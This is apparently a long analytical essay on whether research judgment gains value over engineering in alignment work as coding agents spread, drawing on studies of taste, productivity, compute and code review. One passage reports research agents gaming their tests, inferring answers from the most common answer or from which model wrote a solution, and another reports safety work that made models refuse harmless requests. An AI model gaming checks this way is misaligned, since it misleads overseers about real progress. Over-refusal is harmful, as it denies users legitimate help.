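Progress on prediction looks slower than progress on choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own study. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of the simplest guess, that each score will equal the last one, and the limit set by random variation between runs. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap between the two only in 2030.

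Prediction also helps less with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than with pretraining. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted from the early part of several training runs which would finish best. In pretraining, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol picked gave nearly the best result and used at least a third less training budget than the usual method of continuing the runs that are currently ahead. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the predictions did no better than that method. Alignment researchers outside the big companies rely heavily on fine-tuning, so they can't yet expect the same savings.

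Research judgment also requires much more than forecasting results well. Someone might correctly predict that the model trained on sound advice would give 9 harmful answers out of 100, but they would still have to realize that this model is the right baseline and that the result undermines the original claim.

### Will models acquire research taste?

These results give some support to Anthropic's suggestion that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Models went from guessing outcomes to predicting them usefully, and on scored tasks they now choose experiments more efficiently than specialists do. Anthropic adds that every capability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has improved along a similar curve. It thinks progress could stall if more computing power and data can't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher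 from a competent one, but it considers this unlikely.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports an attempt to train the harder parts of research judgment directly, using citations to measure how good an idea is. One model learned to judge ideas, and a second learned to propose ideas that the first rated highly. The first model also worked on papers from later years and from fields outside its training. But citations measure attention, and a paper that introduces a fashionable benchmark may collect far more of them than a careful demonstration that a popular safety method fails. A model trained this way could get better at predicting which ideas will get attention without getting better at finding what makes AI safer.

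The opposing view is that judgment is hard to train, or even measure, when there is no checkable answer. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a lack of clear signals for learning or evaluating taste. It therefore records which of two plausible directions models choose, rather than scoring their taste as good or bad.

Building TASTE took about 90 hours of expert time and produced 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. Four researchers worked on each of the 45 questions, and for every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring proposals and 60 minutes discussing them. Wen and colleagues trained their system on 6,000 pairs, which they could extract from papers automatically because the answers were already in them. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its study of alignment failures, 6,000 pairs of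 expert preferences would cost about $900,000.

A small research group couldn't afford that, but a frontier company easily could, so expense alone won't keep models from learning what experts prefer. The more serious problem is that the model would also learn the experts' mistakes. If most alignment researchers overrate the same unpromising approach, a model that agrees with them perfectly will overrate it too, and still score very well on a benchmark like TASTE. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn about this kind of consistent error, which more labels from the same people wouldn't reveal.

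However, a skill that is hard to measure isn't necessarily hard for models to acquire. A model might become very good at choosing research problems as a side effect of general progress, and its developers might have no reliable way to show it. They would then have good reason to keep people in charge of those choices even after the model could make them well. Kanke cites an early 2026 METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

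If Anthropic is right, people who invest in judgment because agents are taking over engineering will gain only a temporary advantage. The parts of judgment most exposed to automation are those with quick, clear feedback, such as guessing which of two known techniques will score higher or deciding what to try next against a fixed metric. It makes more sense to learn to choose the metric, notice when it measures the wrong thing, and decide whether a result matters. Those skills may not stay valuable either, but nobody has shown that a model can do these things reliably.

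If the opposing view is right, this kind of judgment will stay scarce, but people will have trouble proving they have it. Experienced researchers agree on proposals only 53 percent of the time, so an applicant's favorite idea may impress one interviewer and bore the next for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Completed work is better evidence because other people can check whether the experiment answered its question. Someone who wants to be hired for their judgment will therefore probably need a record of finished experiments, and will have to get them built and run.

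## When cheaper implementation raises or lowers the value of engineers

Judgment could stay scarce without becoming more valuable. The premise that scarce things gain value when the things they work with become cheap applies to judgment only if cheaper implementation raises demand for it, as cheap printers did for ink. Cheaper implementation could instead lower that demand, as cheap email did for stamps. Whether engineers lose out is a separate question, which depends partly on what people mean by engineering losing value.

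The value of engineers can mean the price of a task, the value of a skill, or the demand for a role. If an agent can write an evaluation script for $5, nobody will pay an engineer $200 for that task. The value of a skill is how much more a team achieves because someone has it. An engineer who knows that scripts can cut off prompts may be worth more once scripts are cheap, because she can check ten of them in the time she used to spend writing one. The demand for a role is the number of research engineers that employers want at a given salary. This also depends on how many experiments they want to run, so an employer could value each engineer more than before and still need fewer of them.

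### Amdahl's law

Anthropic explains its own experience with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As an illustration, suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and coding agents make building and running the experiments 5 times as fast.

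| Work | Hours before | Hours after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running | 60 | 12 | 60% | 23% |
| Deciding and interpreting | 25 | 25 | 25% | 48% |
| Reviewing and writing | 15 | 15 | 15% | 29% |
| Total | 100 | 52 | | |

The project now takes 52 hours, so it is only 1.9 times as fast. Even if building and running took no time, the other 40 hours would remain, so it would be 2.5 times as fast.

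A researcher who decides and interprets in 20 percent less time saves 5 hours in both cases. That used to be 5 percent of the project and is now almost 10 percent. An engineer who builds and runs experiments in 20 percent less time used to save 12 hours and now saves 2.4, which is less than 5 percent of the shorter project. To this extent, Amdahl's law supports the premise. But a larger share of the time does not imply a larger share of the value. Judgment rises to nearly half of the project's time here, even though nobody makes more or better decisions.

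The example also assumes that review takes as long as before, although code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose 5 of the 15 hours of reviewing and writing go to checking code, and those 5 hours triple because there is more code to check. The project then takes 62 hours, and 27 of them need engineering skill (12 for building and running, 15 for checking code). Engineering's share falls from 65 percent to 44 percent, a much smaller drop than the one in the table.

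*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that human work could shift toward checking that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. It recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would replace invented hours like these with measured ones.

Some evidence suggests that choosing what to work on has become a bottleneck too. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which ones to drop.

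### Helping engineers and replacing them

In the 100-hour project, the amount of each kind of work is fixed. Real teams can partly substitute one kind for the other. A team with mediocre ideas can try more of them, and a team with few engineers can think harder about which experiment to run. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists call inputs complements when s is below 1, like printers and ink, and substitutes when it is above 1, like email and stamps.

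A standard formula combines engineering (E) and judgment (J) as follows:

output = [a × E^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a) × J^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets engineering's weight. The formula doesn't work at s = 1, where economists use the Cobb–Douglas form instead. The formula implies that the value of one more unit of judgment, relative to one more unit of engineering, is proportional to (E/J)^(1/s). If engineering becomes 4 times as plentiful and judgment doesn't change, the relative value of a unit of judgment rises by a factor of 4^(1/s), which is 16 when s = 0.5 and 2 when s = 2.

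An engineer, however, is paid for her time. Suppose AI multiplies each engineer's output by A. Every unit of engineering is worth less than before, but she now produces A units an hour. The value of an hour of judgment relative to an hour of engineering therefore changes by this factor:

A^(1/s) / A = A^(1/s − 1)

With A = 4, an hour of judgment becomes four times as valuable relative to an hour of engineering when s = 0.5. When s = 2, its relative value halves, and when s = 1, it doesn't change.

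Now suppose AI replaces engineers. For every unit of engineering that a person supplies, agents supply three more without her help. The total is again 4 units, but she still produces only one unit an hour, and that unit is worth less, by a factor of 16 when s = 0.5 and a factor of 2 when s = 2.

A carpenter who buys a power saw and makes four times as many shelves may earn more even though the price of a shelf falls. If instead a factory opens next door and makes three shelves for every one of hers, the price falls just as far, but she has only as many shelves to sell as before, so she earns less.

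The next table shows whether engineers end up better or worse off than before, which can't be read from the relative values. It assumes a team that starts with equal amounts of engineering and judgment and gives them equal weight. Each entry compares the value after AI quadruples the supply of engineering with the value before.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.6 times | 2.25 times |
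| Value of an hour of judgment | 2.56 times | 1.5 times |
| Value of an hour of engineering if AI helps engineers | 0.64 times | 3 times |
| Value of an hour of engineering if AI replaces them | 0.16 times | 0.75 times |

An hour of judgment gains the same value whether AI helps engineers or replaces them, because only the total amount of engineering matters to the person using it. The difference is who gets paid for the extra engineering. In this example, judgment always becomes more valuable, but engineering gains even more value if AI helps engineers and if engineering and judgment are substitutes.

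Agents probably raise the value of some engineering work and lower the value of other work. When an engineer has to specify, correct and check the work, an agent multiplies what she can produce. But an agent replaces an engineer when a research scientist can take a broken script to it instead of asking her for help, as seems to have happened with many requests for technical help at OpenAI. An engineer who mostly answers routine questions is therefore in a worse position than one who builds environments for testing models, even if they have the same job title.

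### Can more engineering make up for less judgment?

None of the economic studies discussed here estimates s for engineering and judgment in alignment research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the closest figure. It models AI research tasks as complements, with a baseline elasticity of 0.61. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67.

If s were 0.61 and AI made each engineer 4 times as productive, the value of an hour of judgment relative to an hour of engineering would rise by a factor of 2.4. In the team with equal weights, the hour of engineering would keep almost exactly its previous value. If AI supplied the same extra engineering by replacing engineers, the relative value of judgment would rise by a factor of 9.7. But the elasticities used here draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the economy, so they are a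 weak guide to a four-person alignment team.

Tadepalli's model also shows how much Amdahl's law depends on the mix of tasks being fixed. Suppose agents take over 60 percent of the work at no cost, and everyone moves to the remaining 40 percent. If more of one task can't make up for less of another, research output can rise to at most 2.5 times its old level, as in the 100-hour project. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the limit is about 10 times. In either case, the tasks agents can't do end up limiting how fast research goes.

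Some of those tasks are engineering. OpenAI's agents usually fail to build test environments without help, so people who can do this well may benefit from scarcity, like people with good judgment. Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. The engineering that agents can't do becomes more valuable as agents get cheaper at tasks they can already do, but people who specialized in that engineering lose their advantage once agents learn to do it too.

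The answer probably also varies with the research question. On the ten alignment failures, s seems to have been high, because many attempts made up for mediocre early ideas. In the Personas run it seems close to zero, because extra engineering did not make up for the poor design. Judgment should therefore gain the most value on questions without a score. If an engineer finds a way to score one of these questions, guessing the right method matters less and knowing whether the score is any good matters more.

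### More experiments and more people to judge them

The two-input model holds the number of engineers fixed, so it can't show how many a laboratory would want to hire. In the 100-hour project, building and running falls from 60 hours to 12. A laboratory would have to run five times as many projects to keep its engineers busy with the same kind of work. Any increase in the number of projects requires more judgment, because each one still takes 25 hours of deciding and interpreting.

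The project now takes a little over half as many hours as before, which may not be enough of a saving for anyone to run five times as many projects. If building and running had taken 90 of the original 100 hours, the project would now take 28, and a fivefold increase would be more plausible. Engineers therefore have the best chance of staying in demand where implementation used to take up nearly all of a project's hours.

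Small experiments often fit this description, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which is based on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers said that small experiments require mostly coding time, so much faster coding would let people test many more ideas. One of them thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by computing power. The interviews date from March 2024 and concerned research on making AI more capable, but the supplement experiment, like much of alignment research, is small and based on fine-tuning.

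The researchers also warned that results from small models may not carry over to large ones. For example, training on human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers) works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A team that studied only GPT-2 could run a hundred cheap experiments and wrongly conclude that the method is useless.

The additional experiments may also be worth less than the old ones. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that picks apples and note that agents have so far been taking the low-hanging fruit. A team that has already run its most promising experiments will add less promising ones when experiments become easier to run. But researchers also often skip experiments that would make their results more reliable. The supplement team could include its second baseline, its 830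 questions per model and several repeated runs, all of which it might have left out when someone had to build everything by hand.

If judgment becomes much more valuable, more people will try to acquire it. In the case where AI replaces engineers and s = 0.5, judgment gains by a factor of 16. If half of the engineers retrain and become as good as the existing researchers, there are 3.5 units of engineering and 1.5 units of judgment, and the factor falls to about 5.4. Retraining might take years, and some engineers would never become equally good, so the advantage would shrink more slowly than in this example.

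The scarcity argument depends on judgment staying scarce, but AI may supply judgment too, as it already does on tasks with a score. If AI doubled the supply of judgment while quadrupling that of engineering, the factor would fall from 16 to 4 even if nobody retrained.

### When computing power is the limit

Engineering and judgment also require compute for experiments. If a team's processors are already in use all day, writing the next experiment faster only makes the queue longer.

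In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, automated coding lets a company implement experiments faster, while better research taste lets it learn more from each one. As coding improves, the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so further improvements in coding matter "less and less". If AI progress began to accelerate without more hardware, the group would expect better research taste to be the main cause. This is close to the claim that judgment is becoming more valuable relative to engineering, although the group says that many of the model's numbers are intuitive guesses.

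Others dispute how soon computing power becomes the limit. Skeptics of rapid acceleration argue that finding out what works requires experiments, however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs this argument with the same kind of formula as above, using computing power and research labor as inputs. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If that applied to AI research and the inputs had equal weight, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about 6 times as fast with today's hardware.

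Forethought finds this limit implausibly low. Better researchers could run smaller experiments, design them more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same processors. Over the past decade, the largest models have grown faster than the supply of computing power, so the world can run fewer experiments near their size, yet progress has continued. This weakens the objection that only experiments of that size count, which better algorithms don't make more numerous. Forethought's preferred range corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at roughly 30 times today's speed or higher. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also treats expensive experiments as a bottleneck that researchers might work around.

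The five researchers Forethought interviewed were more cautious. They imagined a company with 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in research labor. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Five people found through professional contacts aren't a representative sample, but they had all worked with these limits.

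The available data can't settle the dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how four AI companies combined computing power and staff between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But their largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near that size became more expensive relative to salaries. Counting these large experiments instead of raw computing power gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero. So, depending on the measure, the same 27 observations suggest that labor can easily replace computing power or that it can't replace it at all. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year.

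*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power for experiments and human labor among the possible bottlenecks. Human labor could be a bottleneck if agents lack the taste to do every part of research. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one of the technical bottlenecks, including experiments and computing power, isn't overwhelming.

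Most of this debate is about building more capable models. An alignment team can often use small models and may never need an experiment near the size of the largest ones. But it may have far less computing power than an AI company, so even quite modest experiments can use up all of it.

When computing power is scarce, both good judgment and efficient engineering become more valuable. Suppose a team has 1,000 processor-hours, each experiment uses 10, and one experiment in ten produces an important result. The team gets 10 important results. If better judgment raises the success rate to one in five, it gets 20. If an engineer instead halves the processor time per experiment, the team can run 200 experiments and also gets 20. With both improvements it gets 40, so the engineer's work adds 10 important results for a team with ordinary judgment and 20 for a team with good judgment.

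When the processors are already busy, an engineer who only writes code twice as fast adds nothing. Scarce computing power lowers the value of writing code quickly, the part of engineering that agents have made cheapest, and raises the value of getting more out of each processor-hour. An engineer can do this by fitting more work onto a processor, trying an experiment on a small model before a large one, or catching a cut-off prompt before the team has used 200 processor-hours on it. Deciding when to abandon a run also takes judgment.

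The researchers interviewed by Forethought disagreed about how much there is to gain. One thought that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, which would make choosing well very important. The researchers thought coding bugs waste little time in large experiments, because people usually find them at a smaller scale first, but said some kinds of work, such as reinforcement learning, have more bugs. One view was that the companies already use their processors very efficiently. A small alignment group without specialists probably has more room to improve.

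Agents can do some of this engineering too, as they did in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code. It is harder to cut the cost of an alignment experiment by using fewer questions, a smaller model or a cheaper grader, because each could change the answer. Whoever decides which cost to cut has to know how the experiment works and what it is supposed to show.

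## Does engineering still limit how much alignment research gets done?

A team with a good question and spare computing power can still spend weeks getting an experiment to work. Some people think this holds alignment research back, because the field already has more good ideas than it can test. Wen and colleagues, who used agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem, write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, an undated job advertisement from a machine learning consultancy, calls the field's real bottleneck "capacity, not ideas". The consultancy's alignment team of 25 works with outside researchers who have an idea but no time to pursue it. The researcher talks to the team about once a week, and the team does the rest of the work.

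A team with more ideas than it can test can still gain more from better judgment than from more capacity. Suppose it has 40 ideas, 4 of which would produce an important result, and can test 10 a year. If it picks at random, it can expect one important result in the first year. Doubling its capacity would raise that to two on average, while ranking the ideas perfectly would raise it to four with no extra capacity.

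But nobody ranks ideas that well. Before discussion, the researchers who judged proposals for TASTE agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. Testing twice as many ideas is fairly sure to produce more results, while trying to pick better ones may not. This is the best argument for the throughput view, and it gets stronger the worse people are at predicting what will work.

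Both sources that describe capacity as scarce have an interest in saying so. Wen and colleagues are introducing agents to relieve the shortage, and want to give them well-specified problems so that people have time for vaguer and riskier ones. AE Studio is recruiting, and its whole approach to alignment is to supply capacity. It also wants applicants who can break a complex problem into concrete experiments, so what it calls capacity includes some research judgment.

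In 2024 it was easier to argue that engineering limited how much research got done. Six of the eight researchers Owen interviewed said planning and forming hypotheses mattered enormously, but this work seemed to take them little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method.

The two most optimistic predicted that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a plain description, which could take over at least half of their work. Only two years later, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic do this for many experiments. If writing code was the main limit on research, the amount of finished work should have increased a lot by now.

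### More code and more finished work

In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with AI than without it. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. In later work at Anthropic, however, METR attributed most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress to AI.

A much longer study suggests one reason why the early result was so poor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for checking before they join the shared code.

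By the end of the study, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Part of this increase occurred across the whole company, regardless of which tools each developer used. By comparing developers within the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied each user's output by about 1.46. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and grew with use, so a short trial would have missed most of it.

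The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the data don't show what the extra code accomplished. For example, bug fixes increased faster than new features, and He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The company also didn't limit its developers' spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

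*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked code further along its path to users. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

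| Measure of output | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step from writing code to releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work each step needs, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one step's output and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. With this elasticity and equal weights in the two-input formula used earlier for engineering and judgment, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same.

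They also found that new apps have become more common overall across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't risen. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet.

These results apply only loosely to alignment. The study leaves out software that organisations build for their own use, which includes most research code. Few alignment teams have anything like a release schedule, and their nearest equivalent of a release is a result that other people can trust.

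Anthropic's work is closer to alignment research, and there too, progress has sped up less than code output. Its engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024, but METR's assessment suggests that AI may not have doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. The work people still have to do explains only part of the gap, because a shortage of computing power also slows progress.

### Who reads the code

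The clearest strain He and colleagues saw was in code review. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, so the number with human comments rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without them rose from 61 to about 245. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent.

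The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes as a result, and developers who merged AI-written code were not especially likely to follow it with a bug fix. But these measures miss faults that take longer to appear, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 more. Among those who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71 percent said it had shifted toward matters such as design and intent, while 14 percent disagreed. A majority also said they spent more effort checking that a code change addressed the right problem.

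Developers who used AI to review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This could mean that AI reviewers don't save much time, or that the most overloaded developers are the most likely to try them. The developers found it more helpful when the organisation gave people time and resources for review, or when authors checked their own work more thoroughly before submitting it.

Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but someone else would still have had to find the other two thirds.

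An alignment team may never review a script that it runs only three times. Skipping review avoids a delay, but then nobody notices that the script cuts off the sentence about dangerous fumes. When a company ships a bad change, customers complain and engineers reverse it, whereas a faulty experiment still produces a number, which the team may publish. The hours a team spends on review can therefore be a poor guide to how much review it needs.

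### Engineering that is hard to delegate

Agents help least in large, old codebases. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12 percent, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

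As a related explanation, Demirer suggested to MIT Sloan that AI tools can speed up a slow process as long as it doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Work on old codebases depends heavily on such knowledge. A function may look redundant because the engineer who knows why it exists never wrote the reason down.

A small alignment team that writes new scripts for each project is well placed to benefit from agents, much more so than a team that has to install a safety monitor inside an AI company's main product.

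Training infrastructure is difficult for a similar reason. Owen's interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those who worked on large ones found it a serious challenge. One scheduled training jobs in a carefully maintained spreadsheet. Another said that much of the work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe, so models may have seen few examples of it in training. Agents have improved since then, but OpenAI's agents still launch training runs without help only about a third of the time.

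Wen and colleagues had this kind of trouble when they tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The method uses the model's own preference between two answers to correct the teacher's mistakes, but on the production data those preferences were too weak to be useful. They suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they made the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. It isn't clear whether the method doesn't work at this scale or needs more engineering, and a team that can't tell which may abandon a good idea.

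Realistic tests are hard to build partly because agents are good at finding ways around them. Wen and colleagues had prepared mathematics and coding problems alongside the chat task. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. In coding, the researchers had collected solutions from several models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer, but an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.

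Neither trick is evidence about how to learn from a weak teacher, so the researchers kept both subjects out of the main search. They also considered limiting how often agents could submit answers, but this stopped the cheating only when they allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, which would have made it hard for the agents to learn from their results. Someone had to understand how the data was produced to see what was leaking, and then rebuild the test.

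A safety measure for a real product has to work without making the model worse at anything else. Chen and colleagues' agents often failed at this by making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The problem is worse when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, out of a million requests the filter blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, and no company would want to use it. The team needs to reduce the rate of false alarms to perhaps 0.01 percent. At that rate, a test on 100,000 ordinary requests would produce only about ten false alarms, too few to measure the rate well, so the team needs a much larger test and a system that can run it. The filter also has to keep working when the company changes the model behind it.

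### One pipeline and 26 methods

*Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues, 2026), a medical imaging study, gives an unusually clear account of what people still have to do when an agent writes all the code. The researchers wanted to compare 26 ways of turning a CT scanner's measurements, taken from X-rays that pass through the body from many directions, into a picture. They told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 what to do, and it wrote every line of code.

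Most of the human effort in the study went into a pipeline for converting data from the real scans. The measurements in these scans follow a spiral around the patient, but the methods needed data arranged in flat slices. The agent had to write the pipeline and needed many rounds of supervision before the resulting images were physically correct.

The methods themselves were much easier. The agent got 13 of them working in two days and made about 1,100 attempts to improve its results over the whole study. People spent only hours on the methods and the comparison between them, according to a rough estimate that assumes 7.5 minutes of human work for every saved change to the code. Even several times that would be short for work that normally takes days to months per method.

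The scoring formula shows why the pipeline deserved the attention:

score = 1 − (error of the new method / error of the standard method)

If the new method's error is 6 and the standard method's is 10, the score is 0.4. If a fault in the pipeline then raises the standard method's error to 20 and leaves the new method's unchanged, the score rises to 0.7, although the new method is no better. The same fault could raise all 26 scores, so the ranking might still look reasonable. The team also couldn't rely on the agent to notice problems in the pictures, because it kept missing obvious flaws in them.

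With the time saved on coding, the team added a little noise to one set of scans and scored every method again. The method that had been best on clean scans now scored zero, and the rankings on clean and noisy scans were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Retraining the methods on noisy data raised the correlation to 0.61. Researchers who had spent weeks coding each method might have skipped these tests and recommended a method that fails on slightly noisy scans. This is good evidence for the throughput view, because running more experiments changed the conclusion.

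But judgment was also scarce. People suggested combining parts of existing methods into a single, very small method, and the agent's search for the best combination stalled at a score of about 0.50 after 20 attempts. The agent reached 0.62 only after a person began suggesting directions it hadn't tried.

Every result in an alignment experiment depends on the test environment and the grader, just as the imaging team's results depended on its pipeline. The environment and grader are probably harder to get right. The imaging team could compare its pictures with what physics predicts, but an alignment team often has no independent way to know how a model would behave outside the test.

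### Does this still count as engineering?

Writing code is no longer the main limit on small alignment experiments, at least for teams that can afford good agents. People now spend more of their effort checking the code, fitting it into existing systems and making sure the environment measures what it should. People intervened in most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

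The new bottleneck is human attention and judgment, according to He and colleagues. This judgment is mostly about code, so their account is weaker evidence than it sounds that research judgment is gaining on engineering. Deciding whether a change is safe to merge into a shared training system takes engineering skill, as does working out why a converted scan looks wrong. Code review also involves questions of research judgment, such as whether a test addresses the right problem, and the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey say they now spend more effort on questions like these.

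The throughput view is therefore still partly right, but it is no longer a reason to hire people mainly for writing code quickly. An agent can now do much of the work in Andy Jones's 2021 test for applicants, which was to add a new feature to a machine learning library. In a more useful test, applicants would look for the fault in a working experiment that produces a plausible but false result. People who do well on it should be able to help a team complete more sound experiments, even if they write almost none of the code.

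## Does hands-on engineering build the intuition that judgment needs?

People who can spot the flaw in a plausible experiment have usually had their own experiments go wrong. This casts some doubt on the premise that people can acquire judgment without doing the engineering.

The argument against the premise is that people learn judgment by making predictions and finding out whether they were right, and that running and debugging experiments gives them many chances to do so. Most of these predictions are too small to notice. For instance, a researcher expects a model to refuse a request, and it doesn't. Someone who hands this work to an agent and reads only its summary has fewer chances to find out she was wrong, so she learns less.

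Osmani (2026) makes the same argument about software in general in *Earning taste and judgment*. He credits almost all of his taste to thousands of repetitions of routine coding and bug fixing. Because agents are taking over that work, he thinks junior developers will have to acquire taste on purpose.

How quickly people learn depends on how soon they find out whether they were right. A researcher needs to check about 25 predictions to tell, at two standard errors, whether her hunches are right 70 percent of the time or only 50 percent of the time. If she tests one hunch a week about which change will fix a training problem, that takes half a year. If she finds out only twice a year whether a whole project was worth doing, it takes more than 12 years. People can therefore learn to design experiments mostly from their own practice, but to learn which problems matter, they also need help from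 others who have seen more projects end.

### What researchers recommend

In *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024), Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists the qualities he looks for in collaborators and gives each a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 percent, and driving the direction of the project for 20 percent. A very good collaborator can discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked.

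Perez values speed because researchers usually have many reasonable ideas and can't tell which will work. The first to succeed may be the fifth or the twentieth they try. He also says that people who run many experiments get much better at picking the right experiment the first time. He considers reading papers less useful than running experiments, with some exceptions, such as at the start of a project.

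The 70 percent covers much more than writing code, though. It includes designing the smallest experiment that could test an idea, diagnosing failures and choosing good next steps. Perez also recommends sending a model 10 to 100 messages by hand, which takes no code, before trying anything more elaborate. Fine-tuning comes near the end of his list of methods to try, and reinforcement learning comes last because it is slow and needs complicated code. He gives execution extra weight for newcomers partly because he often chooses the direction of their projects himself.

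Perez wrote this before agents could run most small experiments. A reader of *Tips for empirical alignment research* later asked whether its advice about speed still holds, now that anyone with an agent can test ideas quickly and the hard part is keeping the project on course and recognizing useful results. The reader is probably right that fast coding now matters less. But if researchers learn to choose experiments by running many of them, it matters whether they still learn this when an agent runs them instead.

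Some recommended practices don't depend on who writes the code. Perez asks collaborators to present a ranked list of next steps along with their results, so others can correct the ranking. He also recommends learning to anticipate what a mentor would say. A common way to practice this is to write down the mentor's likely answer before asking, then work out why the real answer was different. Researchers can do the same with papers by guessing the results before reading them. A mentor can answer in minutes, while it may take months of work on the project to find out who was right. But experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so a newcomer who learns from one mentor will also learn that mentor's mistakes.

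Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, puts more emphasis on doubt. In *My research process* (2025), he points out that researchers don't notice their own lack of skepticism, because it "just feels like doing research". He recommends constant, deliberate effort to check that results are robust. Researchers who see only an agent's summary need this habit even more, since the summary may leave out details that would have made them suspicious.

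These accounts come from people who became good researchers before coding agents existed. They had to do the engineering whether or not it taught them anything, so they can't know how well they would have learned without it.

### A score that rises for the wrong reason

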